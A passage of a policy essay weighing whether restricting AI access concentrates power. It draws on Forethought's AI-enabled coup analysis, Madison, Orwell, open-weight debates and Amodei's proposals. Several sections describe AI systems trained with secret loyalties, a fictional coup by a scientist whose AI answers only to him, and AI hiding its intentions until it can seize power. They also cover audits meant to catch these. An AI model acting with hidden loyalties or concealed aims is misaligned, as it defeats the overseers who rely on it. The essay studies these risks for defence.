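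Caplan thinks the length of such a regime depends mainly on succession. On the economics site Econlib (2005), he noted that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao. A regime that could guarantee a loyal successor might last much longer. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Clare (2024) suggests that AI could provide one, because rulers could build their ideology and goals into a system that outlived them. AI could also help them find dissenters and defeat foreign rivals. Clare still thinks a single totalitarian power is unlikely to dominate the world.

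Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He acknowledged that this figure involved guesswork. He repeated it on Econlib (2008) and warned that people who turn to world government to handle global catastrophes "could easily be paving the way" for something worse. Bostrom co-edited the book that included Caplan's chapter, and eleven years later he discussed global governance as a protection against dangerous inventions.

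The warning applies most strongly to Bostrom's more drastic measures. A world government would have no foreign enemies to defeat it, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee. A national licence for AI developers is a much smaller step, and the 5% estimate does not measure how much such a licence would add to the danger.

### Merging AI development into one project

Some people have proposed or predicted a single government-backed project that would replace several competing AI developers. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI work within a few years. He also wrote about a trillion-dollar cluster of chips that would use 20% of American electricity. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thought such a cluster would probably be too expensive for any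 company and would need a state.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, explored a partnership led by the United States, with allied governments and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. He would give the partnership the newest AI chips first, and perhaps exclusively, rather than ban private developers from training frontier models. The partnership would resell those chips once it had the next generation. A company could join the partnership, build on its models or train smaller ones. Belfield accepts that this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

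He ranks three arrangements (private companies, a national project and an allied one) on seven desirable properties. The national project comes first for security against theft and last for resistance to misuse by whoever runs it. These rankings are his own judgements, not measurements, but they illustrate the argument that restricting access changes who can abuse a technology. He cites the Manhattan Project as an extreme example of secrecy. It built the first atomic bombs with money from an account that officials hid from the Vice President and Congress.

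Belfield expects an allied project to be safer because the United States would have to consult its partners, who could leave if they objected. But he expects the US government to make the final decisions, and he doubts that East Asian allies would break with a country they rely on for defence. Their threat to leave would be strongest at the start, while the project still needed their factories. Once the project had a long lead, an ally that left might lose more than the project would.

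### Ruling without soldiers or officials

A single AI project might be more dangerous than past concentrations of power because AI could replace the people whose cooperation rulers have always needed. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy, and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these people can refuse. Mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

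If AI systems could do all the jobs a ruler now relies on people to do, the ruler would no longer need anyone's cooperation. Strikes would be much less effective because the ruler could replace the strikers. After a coup, the new ruler could even get rid of the people who had helped.

This would take AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design and hacking, along with robots that can fight in place of soldiers. No such AI existed in April 2025, but Forethought reported that many researchers and industry leaders thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. Two years earlier, Howard had argued there was time to wait, citing an estimate that transformative AI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043.

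Forethought lists AI that is openly loyal to a single leader as one of three things that would make a coup more likely. In one of its scenarios, tension with a rival country leads an army to buy robots in a hurry. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. A better rule would be hard to write, because the authorities may disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis. Commanders may also refuse to buy machines that can overrule them.

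Another is secret loyalty. Someone could train an AI system to appear to serve the government while actually serving someone else. The head of an AI company would be in the best position to do this, especially if AI systems had already replaced the engineers who might notice. Each generation of AI could then pass the loyalty on to the next, until an army deployed a system that had it. Researchers have already trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but in 2025 the deception was basic and easy to discover.

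Neither of these factors depends much on whether the public has access to AI. An army could buy robots that obey only the president even if every citizen had a strong open-weight model. Access restrictions matter more for Forethought's remaining factor, which is that a few people could have much stronger AI than everyone else.

### Exclusive access

Forethought expects there to be fewer projects at the frontier and fewer people inside each project who can use its best systems.

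By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Rising costs could reduce the number of competitors further, and faster progress could do the same if the first company to automate AI research pulled away from the rest. Governments might also merge projects to keep the technology from terrorists and rival states, and a congressional commission had already called for a Manhattan Project for AI. A leading developer could then protect its position by buying up chips or lobbying for restrictions on its competitors.

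Safety restrictions would widen the gap between AI projects run by governments or large firms and everyone else. Developers will probably not release AI that can design weapons or carry out advanced hacking, and they already use new models internally for months before releasing them. That delay matters more when progress is fast. Suppose, as a simplification, that a single number measured a model's ability. If that number doubled every year, a six-month delay would leave the public with about 70% of what insiders had. If it doubled every month, the public would have less than 2%.

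Many employees at AI companies can use versions of the models with few safeguards. Forethought expects this to change as the models become more dangerous. A chief executive could still demand private, unmonitored access, saying that monitoring slowed work or created legal risks, and a head of state could cite national security. If AI systems took over the research, fewer employees would know what the company was building. In 2025 no rule required developers to tell the public what their internal models could do.

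A small group with exclusive access to the most advanced AI could design autonomous weapons without engineers who might alert the authorities, or hack robots an army had already deployed. Controlling part of the army could be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept the others from intervening. Exclusive access would also make secret loyalties in AI systems harder to find, because auditors with weaker AI might miss what the leading developer had hidden.

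Forethought combines these dangers in a fictional example. In 2030 the US government merges frontier AI development into "Project Prometheus" under a scientist named Nathan Reeves, who replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Reeves fears that the Pentagon will misuse his work. He follows the advice of an AI system that only he can use and makes all later systems secretly loyal to himself. The armed forces deploy these systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, robots surround the White House and Reeves declares himself head of state.

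A story like this shows how a measure that governments adopt for security could create the conditions for a coup. It is not evidence that a coup is likely, since it requires a military that buys most of its equipment from one source and auditors who miss every warning. Forethought's argument is narrower than Howard's, because its remedies, such as sharing strong systems with several independent groups, do not require releasing the weights to the public.

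### Concentration that would happen anyway

The break-even formula counts only the concentration of power that a restriction adds, because the restriction did not cause the rest. If a few companies would have controlled AI anyway, their power is dangerous but is not an argument against the restriction.

Training costs were already concentrating AI before governments placed any serious limits on who could build it. Belfield uses estimates of $50,000 to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4, though Howard's figure for GPT-4 was about $100 million. By July 2026, Konwinski put the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. Howard's expectation that hundreds of companies could build their own models looks much less realistic at that price.

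Large developers can also spread the cost of training over more customers. If a model costs $10 billion to train, a company with 500 million customers has to recover $20 from each, while a company with 5 million has to recover $2,000. After training, serving each additional customer costs comparatively little. Forethought therefore compares frontier AI to a natural monopoly, an industry in which one large supplier can undercut everyone else.

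However, a rich developer can still publish its weights, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3. Because training is so expensive, the public depends on the few developers who are willing to publish, and a ban on open-weight releases would stop them. High training costs therefore don't make such a ban harmless. The ban would not affect a company that already planned to keep its model closed for commercial reasons.

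Governments can usually get AI whether or not the public can. They can buy it, order companies to supply it or download the same open-weight models as everyone else. A ban on public access therefore doesn't by itself give a government new abilities, but it does widen the gap between the government and the public. Some restrictions also add to the government's own power. A government that can revoke a company's licence can use that threat to pressure the company, and one that runs the only frontier project may not need to pressure companies at all.

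| Cause of concentration | What would happen anyway | What a restriction could add |
|---|---|---|
| Training costs | A few rich developers lead | Compliance costs, and a licence that newcomers must obtain |
| Closed models | Many developers keep their weights to sell access | Developers who would have published are unable to |
| Delayed release | Insiders use new models months early | A longer wait if officials must approve each release |
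| Fewer projects | Weaker competitors drop out | A government merges the remaining projects |
| Fewer people inside a project | AI replaces some researchers | Security rules exclude more of those who remain |

Some rules could also reduce the danger of power concentrating in private companies. A company that has to let outside experts test its models will find it harder to hide what they can do. Anderljung and colleagues proposed such testing along with licensing, so part of their plan works against the secretive companies that Howard fears. It also gives the government more information about those companies and more power over them, which people who mainly fear companies might welcome but people who share Caplan's fear of the state might not.

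How much control shifts to governments and large firms depends on the restriction. Requiring a classifier on a closed model doesn't take the model away from anyone who had it. Banning open-weight releases removes the public's main way of getting its own copy of a strong model, and merging every frontier project into one also removes the competitors who might have noticed what the remaining project was doing.

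## The case that wide access protects against tyranny

Howard and Forethought both fear a world in which a few people hold a technology that everyone else lacks. Supporters of the dispersal argument want so many people to have the technology that no ruler can safely ignore them. People made this argument about muskets and atomic bombs long before anyone applied it to AI.

### Madison's half a million militiamen

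In January 1788, James Madison wrote *Federalist No. 46* to help persuade New Yorkers to accept the proposed US Constitution, whose opponents feared that the new federal government would build an army and overpower the states. He thought no country could keep more than one person in a hundred in a standing army, which gave the United States at most 25,000 or 30,000 soldiers. He expected them to face a militia of nearly half a million armed citizens, or about 17 to 20 for every soldier.

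State governments that people trusted would also direct the militia and appoint its officers from among the militiamen. Madison thought Europeans might be able to overthrow their rulers with guns alone. If they also had local governments to organise them, he was sure that every tyranny in Europe would fall.

He expected most disputes to stop well short of war, because citizens could refuse to cooperate with federal officers and state legislatures could obstruct them. He also found the scenario far-fetched, since voters would first have to elect one traitor after another and keep supplying an army that was going to attack them.

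Madison could compare headcounts because a militiaman's musket was about as good as a soldier's. Outnumbering an army 17 to one means much less when the army has tanks and aircraft.

### Orwell on cheap and costly weapons

In *You and the Atom Bomb* (October 1945), George Orwell complained that hardly anyone was asking how difficult the atomic bomb was to make. He proposed that "the common people have a chance" when the dominant weapon is cheap and simple, and that despotism tends to follow when it is expensive or hard to make.

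Orwell argued that muskets made the American and French revolutions possible because they were simple enough to produce almost anywhere. Rifles were more complex but still cheap and easy to smuggle, so even poor nations could fight for their independence. After that, he wrote, every advance in weaponry had favoured the state over the individual. By his count, five states could wage a large-scale war in 1939 and only three in 1945. He thought the atomic bomb would continue the trend because building it took an enormous industrial effort. He expected two or three super-states to avoid fighting one another and to use the threat of the bomb against people who could not retaliate.

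The largest nuclear powers did avoid open war with one another. But most colonies won their independence within a few decades, so the price of the dominant weapon was not the only factor. Orwell had allowed for exceptions, and he wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

George Orwell thought that an atomic bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have plunged the world into barbarism, or might have ended the police state. Nick Bostrom imagined a similar bomb and expected survivors to live under a harsher police state than before.

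A hundred thousand people with rifles can resist an army, but one of them acting alone can't hold a city hostage. If they had cheap atomic bombs instead, any one of them could destroy the city, even if the other 99,999 were peaceful. The argument that wide access protects against tyranny therefore works best for tools that give little power to one person but a lot to a large group.

### Raising the price of mass murder

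In *Of Holocausts and Gun Control* (1997), law professor Daniel Polsby and Don Kates, an attorney and criminologist, applied the argument to genocide, in which they included the mass killing of political opponents. They argue that the more tightly a country restricts civilian weapons, the more likely its government is to murder its own people.

Polsby and Kates argue that without firearms, the larger or stronger party to a fight nearly always wins. A gun makes even a weak person risky to attack, including for an attacker who also has one. A ban removes that risk for the government's agents, who keep their own guns. Polsby and Kates compare the risk to a higher price for cigarettes, which makes smoking less common but doesn't stop everyone. They acknowledge that disarmed people usually do not go on to be murdered, and that armed resistance would not always defeat a government determined to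 kill.

The theory that an armed population deters tyranny is hard to test because much of the benefit its proponents claim would be invisible. A plot with little chance of success attracts few conspirators, so nobody can observe the coup or massacre that was prevented. The proponents' main evidence is that none of the principal genocides of the twentieth century struck an armed population. Historical research would have to establish whether that is true and whether disarmament was the reason.

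Polsby and Kates also concede that a reader could accept all of this and still favour strict gun laws, because they think tyranny is too unlikely, and armed citizens too weak, to justify the accidents and murders. In terms of the break-even formula, they give a reason to expect disarmament to raise the yearly chance of mass killing by the state, but they do not estimate by how much.

### Four ways that wide access could restrain the powerful

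Deterrence is the mechanism that Polsby and Kates describe, in which rulers hold back because repression would cost them too much. People who favour wide access also rely on three mechanisms that don't require anybody to fight:

- Independent scrutiny means that outsiders can use the tool to check what the powerful are doing, as reporters did with satellite pictures, or can examine the tool itself.
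- Freedom from a supplier means that someone who owns a tool outright can keep using it after a company or government objects.
- Competition among holders means that rivals limit what any one of them can charge or demand. Madison's state governments did something similar, since each had its own officials and militia.

How much each mechanism matters depends on the technology.

| Mechanism | Weapons | Cryptography | AI models |
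|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The main argument for wide ownership | Indirect, by making it costly to spy on everyone | Unclear, because rulers can use AI too |
| Scrutiny | Very little | Protects informants, but also hides officials' messages | Outsiders can test and modify open weights |
| Freedom from a supplier | Partial, since guns need ammunition | Strong, since anyone can run a published method | Strong for a model already downloaded |
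| Competition | Matters if rival authorities are armed | Modest, through a choice of products | One of the main arguments for open weights |

Cryptography, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, may be the technology for which wide access is easiest to defend. It can't physically injure anyone, although criminals can use it to plan. When messages are encrypted, a government that used to read everyone's by tapping a cable has to break into phones one at a time. Each person who encrypts a message gets some protection even if few others do.

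Some people make a similar claim about digital money. *America Should Out-Open China*, from the cryptocurrency lobbying group Coin Center, calls Bitcoin a check on rulers who pay for repression by devaluing the currency. That check is fairly weak, because a government can still tax people and seize property that they can't hold digitally.

### A simple model of deterrence

Some invented numbers help show when a widely available tool would deter a government. Suppose a regime would gain 100 from repressing its people. Of 1,000 citizens, 50 resist, and each reduces that gain by 1 through strikes, publicity or fighting. The regime still gains 50, so the resistance does not deter it.

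Now suppose a tool triples each resister's effect. The regime's losses from repression would rise to 150, and it would be better off leaving people alone. But if the tool also makes the regime three times as good at suppressing resistance, those losses return to 50 and the regime is better off repressing people again. Orwell's condition that there be no "answer" to a weapon rules out this second case.

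In general, let *n* be the number of resisters, *t* the factor by which the tool multiplies each resister's effect, *s* the factor by which it improves suppression, and *G* the regime's gain. The tool deters repression when

*n* × *t* / *s* > *G*.

So if the regime gained from repression before the tool existed, and the number of resisters stays the same, spreading the tool can deter repression only if it helps citizens more than it helps the regime. Even then, enough people have to resist. If the tool triples each resister's effect and doesn't improve suppression, 33 resisters would inflict a loss of 99 on the regime, just too little to deter it, and 34 would inflict a loss of 102, which is enough.

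Enough resisters also need to have the tool. If 50 people resist but only 20 have it, the regime loses 90 (20 × 3 + 30) and still benefits from repression. At least 26 of the 50 must have it for the loss to exceed 100. A tool that reached only a few technically skilled dissidents might therefore change very little.

The comparison looks better for dispersal if the regime is going to have the tool anyway.

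| Who has the tool | Cost of repression | Repression worth 100 | Repression worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | Goes ahead | Deterred |
| Citizens only | 150 | Deterred | Deterred |
| The regime only | About 17 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Both | 50 | Goes ahead | Deterred |

Citizens are safer when both they and the regime have the tool than when a restriction leaves it with the regime alone, because the regime would then find even minor repression worthwhile. They are still no safer than before the tool was invented. The comparison matters for AI because governments can usually obtain models whether or not the public can.

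The model assumes that the regime knows how much it will lose if people resist. A ruler who underestimates this may attack anyway, and both sides would then suffer the losses that were supposed to prevent the attack.

### What advocates of open weights said in 2026

Most of the 2026 arguments for open-weight AI are about companies, and deterring a violent government hardly comes up. Many start from dependence on a supplier. Three companies handle about 88% of the AI use that American businesses build into their own software, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works for the AI company Reflection. According to Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026), the operator of a closed model can monitor its customers, hide flaws from them, raise prices or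 withdraw the service. Someone who has downloaded a model can avoid most of these problems.

Konwinski argues that a company that controls access to the frontier starts to see itself, and to act, as the governor of the technology instead of one of its builders. He accepts that many leaders of AI companies are thoughtful, but adds that "good intentions are not a governance system".

*Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, a June 2026 op-ed by Kevin Xu and a co-author, argues mainly from competition. It describes Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly and open models as the only counterweight for startups, universities and businesses. Its precedent is Linux, the free operating system that broke Microsoft's hold and now runs most cloud computing. Open weights let many firms compete in a similar way. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that any company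 with servers can sell access to an open-weight model, which pushes the price toward the cost of the computing. Without that pressure, a few companies could charge as much as customers would pay. Martin Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, says he would pay ten times today's prices without hesitation.

A company that everyone depends on can dictate how people use its product as well as charge high prices. That control, rather than the prices, links monopoly to tyranny. A 2024 essay from Chatham House, a British think tank, treated decentralising power over AI as a goal in its own right, comparable to breaking up monopolies. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) likewise compares a mix of open, public and private AI development to the New Deal view of antitrust law as a way to discipline private power as well as lower prices.

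Xu and his co-author argue that open models are safer because more people can find and correct their faults. They borrow this argument from open-source software, where anyone can read the code. The comparison is loose, since nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights. But outsiders who have the weights can run tests that the developer never approved, and retrain the model to remove behaviour such as political censorship.

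Some advocates of wide access worry about the state. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that restricting open models could make it easier for a government to interfere with people's access to information. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), by an AI safety researcher, notes that there were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy era and that the National Security Agency was tracking real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there. In both cases, the author thinks, people later realised that they had given up too much freedom for protection. He concludes that no party, including an AI system itself, should have "a monopoly on intelligence".

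But governments also benefit from not depending on a supplier. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that the US government can run them on classified computers, cut off from outside networks, without negotiating any usage policy. A company can refuse to serve officials who use its closed model to track protesters, but it can't stop them from using a model whose weights anyone can download.

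### Scott Alexander's wager

In August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that he expected open-weight AI to end badly but would let it continue for now.

He agrees with advocates that open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user. If AI becomes central to the economy, he writes, this could be the difference between "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs" (yeomen were farmers who owned their land). But open weights also mean that nobody can stop criminals from using the model, since anyone who downloads the weights can retrain it to hack.

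He would still wait, because he thinks governments ignore warnings and then overreact to the first small disaster. He finds that tolerable if a small disaster is likely to come before a large one. He expects AI to double the deadliness of a biological attack before multiplying it by a thousand, so an early attack might kill two people instead of one, and the government would then ban open weights. He makes an exception for AI systems that plan to seize power, because they would hide their intentions until they could win. But the best closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, so if those closed models were trustworthy, they could warn people and help them prepare.

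Alexander recognises that biological attacks are rare enough, and AI progress fast enough, that the small disaster might never happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI takes two years to go from doubling an attack's deadliness to multiplying it by a thousand, and that serious attempts occur at random about once every five years. The chance of no attempt during those two years is about 67% (*e*^−0.4). Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, which would lower that figure, and he thinks a wave of hacking would alarm the government first in any case.

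His plan also has to work without recalling models already released. A ban after the first attack would stop new releases but leave existing models on people's drives. That might be enough if abilities grow gradually from one release to the next, since the most dangerous models would not yet be public. If one release brought a large jump, the ban would come too late.

Alexander thinks there are other ways to avoid becoming corporate serfs, but that they are "fewer and harder". Given what open weights might achieve, he feels their supporters deserve a chance to prove him wrong.

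### Whether people would act together

Resisting a government is dangerous, and people who stay home share the benefits if the resistance succeeds. Suppose each of the 50 resisters in the model will join only if he expects at least 30 others to. Then either all 50 join or nobody does. If nobody joins, a tool that multiplies each resister's strength makes no difference, however powerful it is.

In Madison's account, the state governments could write to one another, agree on a plan and call out the militia, so no citizen had to be the first to resist. He assumed that a federal attack would threaten every state at once and cause "general alarm", but a government that persecutes one unpopular group at a time may never cause such alarm. Polsby and Kates quote John Locke's remark that a few oppressed men can't disturb a government if most people do not feel concerned. Locke was explaining why a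 right of revolution would not lead to constant revolts, but his remark also implies that a small minority may get no help.

The other three mechanisms need fewer people. One reporter with satellite pictures can expose a false statement, and one company that owns its model can ignore a supplier's threat. Wide access to AI could therefore restrain the powerful to some extent even if nobody organised a revolt. But exposure has little effect unless courts, voters or officials act on it.

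### When private groups turn the tool on their neighbours

Some people who arm themselves against tyranny have a very broad idea of what tyranny is. Polsby and Kates, writing two years after an anti-government extremist bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City, admit that the law can't tell a responsible citizen from a violent one until he acts, "by which time some life or lives will be beyond saving". They answer that revolution is a right of the people as a whole, after a long series of abuses and once peaceful remedies have failed. This is a reasonable moral rule, but it won't restrain someone who wrongly believes its conditions have been met.

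Governments can also recruit private killers. Polsby and Kates cite Indonesia in the 1960s, where the government lent guns to civilians who helped kill about half a million suspected Communists. They argue that the killers would have had a much harder time if the victims had also been armed. They accept that the result might have been civil war, but they expect a targeted group to prefer that to genocide.

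*Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that openly releasing AI models permanently gives people abilities that current safeguards can't always stop them from misusing. It recommends publishing weights where that is safe and delaying release where it is not. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts the spread of power among the benefits of openness, but weighs those benefits against the added risks at each stage. Neither paper rules out wide access in general. A model that helps people organise, write and check official claims may be worth releasing even if one that helps them design viruses is not.

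### Owning a model without the computers to run it

An AI model's power depends partly on how many copies its owner can run. Suppose one copy needs eight specialised chips. A government with 100,000 chips could run 12,500 copies at once, while a citizens' group with the same weights and 80 chips could run ten. That 1,250-fold gap puts the group at a far greater disadvantage than a militiaman with a musket faced against a single soldier.

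The gap is even larger in research. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues that smaller laboratories can't use open models to start a runaway cycle of AI improvement because they have far too little computing power. The writer, who works for a company that serves such models, presents this as a reason not to fear them. Alexander also finds it reassuring that people can use an open model but can't improve on it as a leading laboratory would. But the shortage of computing power that makes open weights less dangerous also makes them a weaker check on the companies and governments at the frontier.

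Advocates can reply that citizens without their own chips can rent computing from the many companies that host open models, and that fine-tuning is cheap. Many useful tasks, such as searching leaked documents, need only a few copies of a model. But a government can order hosting companies to turn customers away, so a dissident who rents still depends on a supplier. She also depends on somebody to publish the next model. The Manhattan Institute notes that the leading open models come from firms subject to Beijing's laws, and that American companies publish weights only when they choose to.

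*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which generally favours openness, accepts that chip manufacturing will remain concentrated. It proposes that several countries jointly oversee any controls on the hardware, so that no single company or government can use the controls to make others dependent. *The Digital Gorilla* suggests public AI infrastructure, like a utility, so that people do not have to rely entirely on companies. That would help a university or a small business much more than a dissident, because the government she was trying to restrain could be supplying her computers.

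## The case for restricting access and limiting the holder

A dissident who has to rent computers from the government she opposes can't rely on that access to restrain it, so she depends on other limits on its power. People who worry about both misuse by the public and abuse by those who hold the technology tend to think such limits matter more than the number of holders. They would keep the most dangerous tools from the public and also limit what the remaining holders can do.

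### A strong state and a society that can restrain it

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson set out the general version of this view. They argue that people are free only in a narrow corridor, where the state is strong enough to suppress private violence and society is strong enough to control the state. People live in fear of officials where nobody can restrain the state, and where the state is too weak they live in fear of feuds and warlords, or under customs so strict that they have little choice about how to live.

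As the state becomes more capable, citizens have to get better at watching it and organising against it to keep the two in balance. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place. Ancient Athens, one of their examples, strengthened its public institutions while letting citizens vote to exile for ten years any politician who had become too powerful.

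By this reasoning, a government that acquires much better surveillance needs better courts, newspapers and auditors at about the same time. But the theory gives no measure of how much better they must be. A society's power is hard to measure except by seeing whether its government behaves, so the theory is better at explaining past cases than at predicting whether a new rule will hold.

The break-even example gives a rough idea of how reliable a limit would have to be. Taking the tool from private holders prevented 10,000 expected deaths a year. If it also raised the state's yearly chance of killing ten million people by 0.15 percentage points, it would add 15,000 expected deaths and do more harm than good. Suppose that limits on the state would halve this rise if they held, and that they hold with probability *q*. The added deaths are then 15,000 × (1 − *q*/2), which equals 10,000 when *q*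 is two thirds. The limits therefore need a more than two-thirds chance of holding under a ruler who wants to break them. Decades of obedience by rulers who never wanted to break them are poor evidence that they would hold under one who did.

### Rules for AI systems and their commanders

Forethought proposes the most detailed list of limits, because it fears that AI could let a ruler do without the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Developers already write documents describing how a model should behave and train the model to follow them. Forethought would add to these documents that AI systems must obey the law and refuse to help anyone get around a developer's security or plant a secret loyalty in the next model. Contracts between companies and governments could further limit how governments use AI.

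In the armed forces, no single person should be able to command enough robots for a coup. Each junior officer could be in charge of a small group, so that a general could command the robots only through human subordinates. Alternatively, several people could have to approve any order to a large group, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so human soldiers would have to deal with any uprising.

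These rules could fail because many steps towards a coup look like ordinary work. Lobbying is legal, and anyone repairing a software flaw has to find it first, as an attacker does. Misuse may be visible only across many conversations, so Forethought wants developers to keep logs and review them later. Strict rules also slow legitimate work, which gives an ambitious leader an excuse to drop the rules.

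Somebody also has to interpret the rules. If AI systems follow what a rule's author meant, the author could have intentions that aren't clear from the text. If the systems defer to a committee, the committee could order a coup. Forethought points out that an army would probably ignore a supreme court that baselessly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature. But AI systems trained to defer completely would obey it. Letting each system interpret the text for itself avoids both problems but encourages people to look for loopholes. Forethought doesn't claim to have solved this, and mainly recommends testing the rules against a huge number of unusual cases before anyone relies on them.

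### Audits, shared access and several suppliers

A dishonest developer could train a model to behave perfectly whenever somebody tests it. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty therefore needs access to the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally to the training code and the record of who changed it. Forethought would also split development between teams and have several people review all the code. Developers would record a digital fingerprint of the weights right after training and store it in several safe places, so that anyone could later detect tampering. The fingerprint wouldn't help detect a loyalty planted during training, because it would be taken from weights that were already compromised.

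These controls have to bind even the senior executives who pay for them. To keep auditors from falling behind the developer, Forethought also wants to share strong AI among several bodies, with different arrangements for different abilities:

| What the AI can do | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Plan political or other strategy | The public where possible, otherwise employees, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |
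| Find and exploit software flaws | First the people who secure critical systems, then others |
| Carry out AI research | Employees on several teams, and auditors |
| Design weapons | Few people, supervised by several government bodies |

Each additional holder could leak the model or have it stolen, and a holder with far more computers than the others would still have an advantage.

The last of Forethought's main remedies is for armies to buy AI from several suppliers. This would make it less likely that the whole robot force is compromised, but more likely that part of it is. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier has a 10% chance of having planted a secret loyalty. With one supplier, there is a 10% chance that the entire force is compromised. With three independent suppliers, each providing a third of the robots, that chance falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least a third of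 the force is compromised rises to about 27%.

Three suppliers are much safer than one if a plotter needs the whole force, but more dangerous if a third of it would be enough. Which case applies depends on whether the other robots would fight back. If all three suppliers build on one developer's model, they are not independent, and the army is back to a single 10% risk. Forethought therefore also wants the suppliers to use models from several AI developers.

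### Amodei's limits on companies and governments

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified outside body would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. This body could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas.

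Under this limit, an official could not lawfully block a model for criticising the president. A determined official might still find a permitted reason, since almost any model that writes good code poses some cyber risk. Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but the essay doesn't describe that protection. Much would depend on whether a company could appeal to a court that understood the evidence.

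The June proposal was about deployment, while Forethought worries most about models that a company keeps for itself. In November, Amodei published a broader outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), it includes risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access". Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor. According to a hostile commentary, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the plan would also let the government block training and internal use. That would cover the models Forethought worries about, but it would also make the regulator much more powerful.

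Amodei wants limits on the state as well. His June essay proposes four:

- Autonomous weapons would have to answer to courts, legislation and senior human overseers. A judge or a legal panel might control an off switch.
- Nobody could use fully autonomous weapons inside the country, ideally including the police.
- Government agencies could no longer buy personal data from companies for mass analysis. The practice is legal now, but AI can infer far more from the same data.
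- Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have access to AI at least as capable as the government's own in that case.

Like the dispersal argument, the last proposal gives citizens the same tool as the state, but only for disputes with the state. It would be hard to enforce if the government kept secret which system it had used. An army that maintains its own robots could also disconnect the off switch. Forethought recommends hard-coding such switches so that they do not depend on the model following instructions.

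Amodei had already argued for stricter limits in his January essay. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he sees a democracy's use of mass surveillance and mass propaganda against its own people as entirely illegitimate, and that he would consider a constitutional amendment to protect civil liberties. He finds autonomous weapons and AI strategists harder to judge, because democracies may need them for defence. His main worry about them is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

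But he would let democracies use the same tools against autocracies abroad. A system built to sway a foreign population could probably sway a domestic one with few changes, so only the law would prevent a government from using it on its own citizens. The Decoder notes that Anthropic had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, and that its models reached classified networks through partners such as Palantir, which also sells to the US immigration police. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon was over limits of this kind.

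Amodei offers fewer ways to limit companies. He notes that the East India Company took on some of the powers of a state, and writes that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". But apart from regulation, his only concrete example of a check on companies is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body designed to hold Anthropic to its mission.

### Graded access for defenders

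Refusing everyone a dangerous ability can leave defenders without help in an emergency. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to the Manhattan Institute, safeguards on frontier models blocked the staff's requests for help analysing the attack. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run on their own servers.

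Graded access, also called differential access, is meant to prevent this. A developer first rates how well its model can carry out cyber operations, for example from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-funded state). The model's overall rating is its highest rating in any area, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another is rated 5. The higher the rating, the fewer people get the full model.

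The developer would sort applicants by how securely they could handle the model and how many other people their work protects. The maker of a major operating system might get the model with hardly any safeguards. A small security company could use it to prove that a flaw was exploitable, but not to plan an attack on a particular target. Everyone else would get a version that refuses risky requests. The developer could widen access as people repaired old software.

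Graded access is meant to give defenders the head start that made software safest in the earlier example with 100 flaws, but it also makes approved accounts worth stealing. Hospitals, schools and water utilities are also attractive targets that often lack the staff to use such a tool, and they could end up in the lowest grade. The best remedy is probably to favour defenders whose work protects others, since a software company's repair also protects hospitals that don't use the model.

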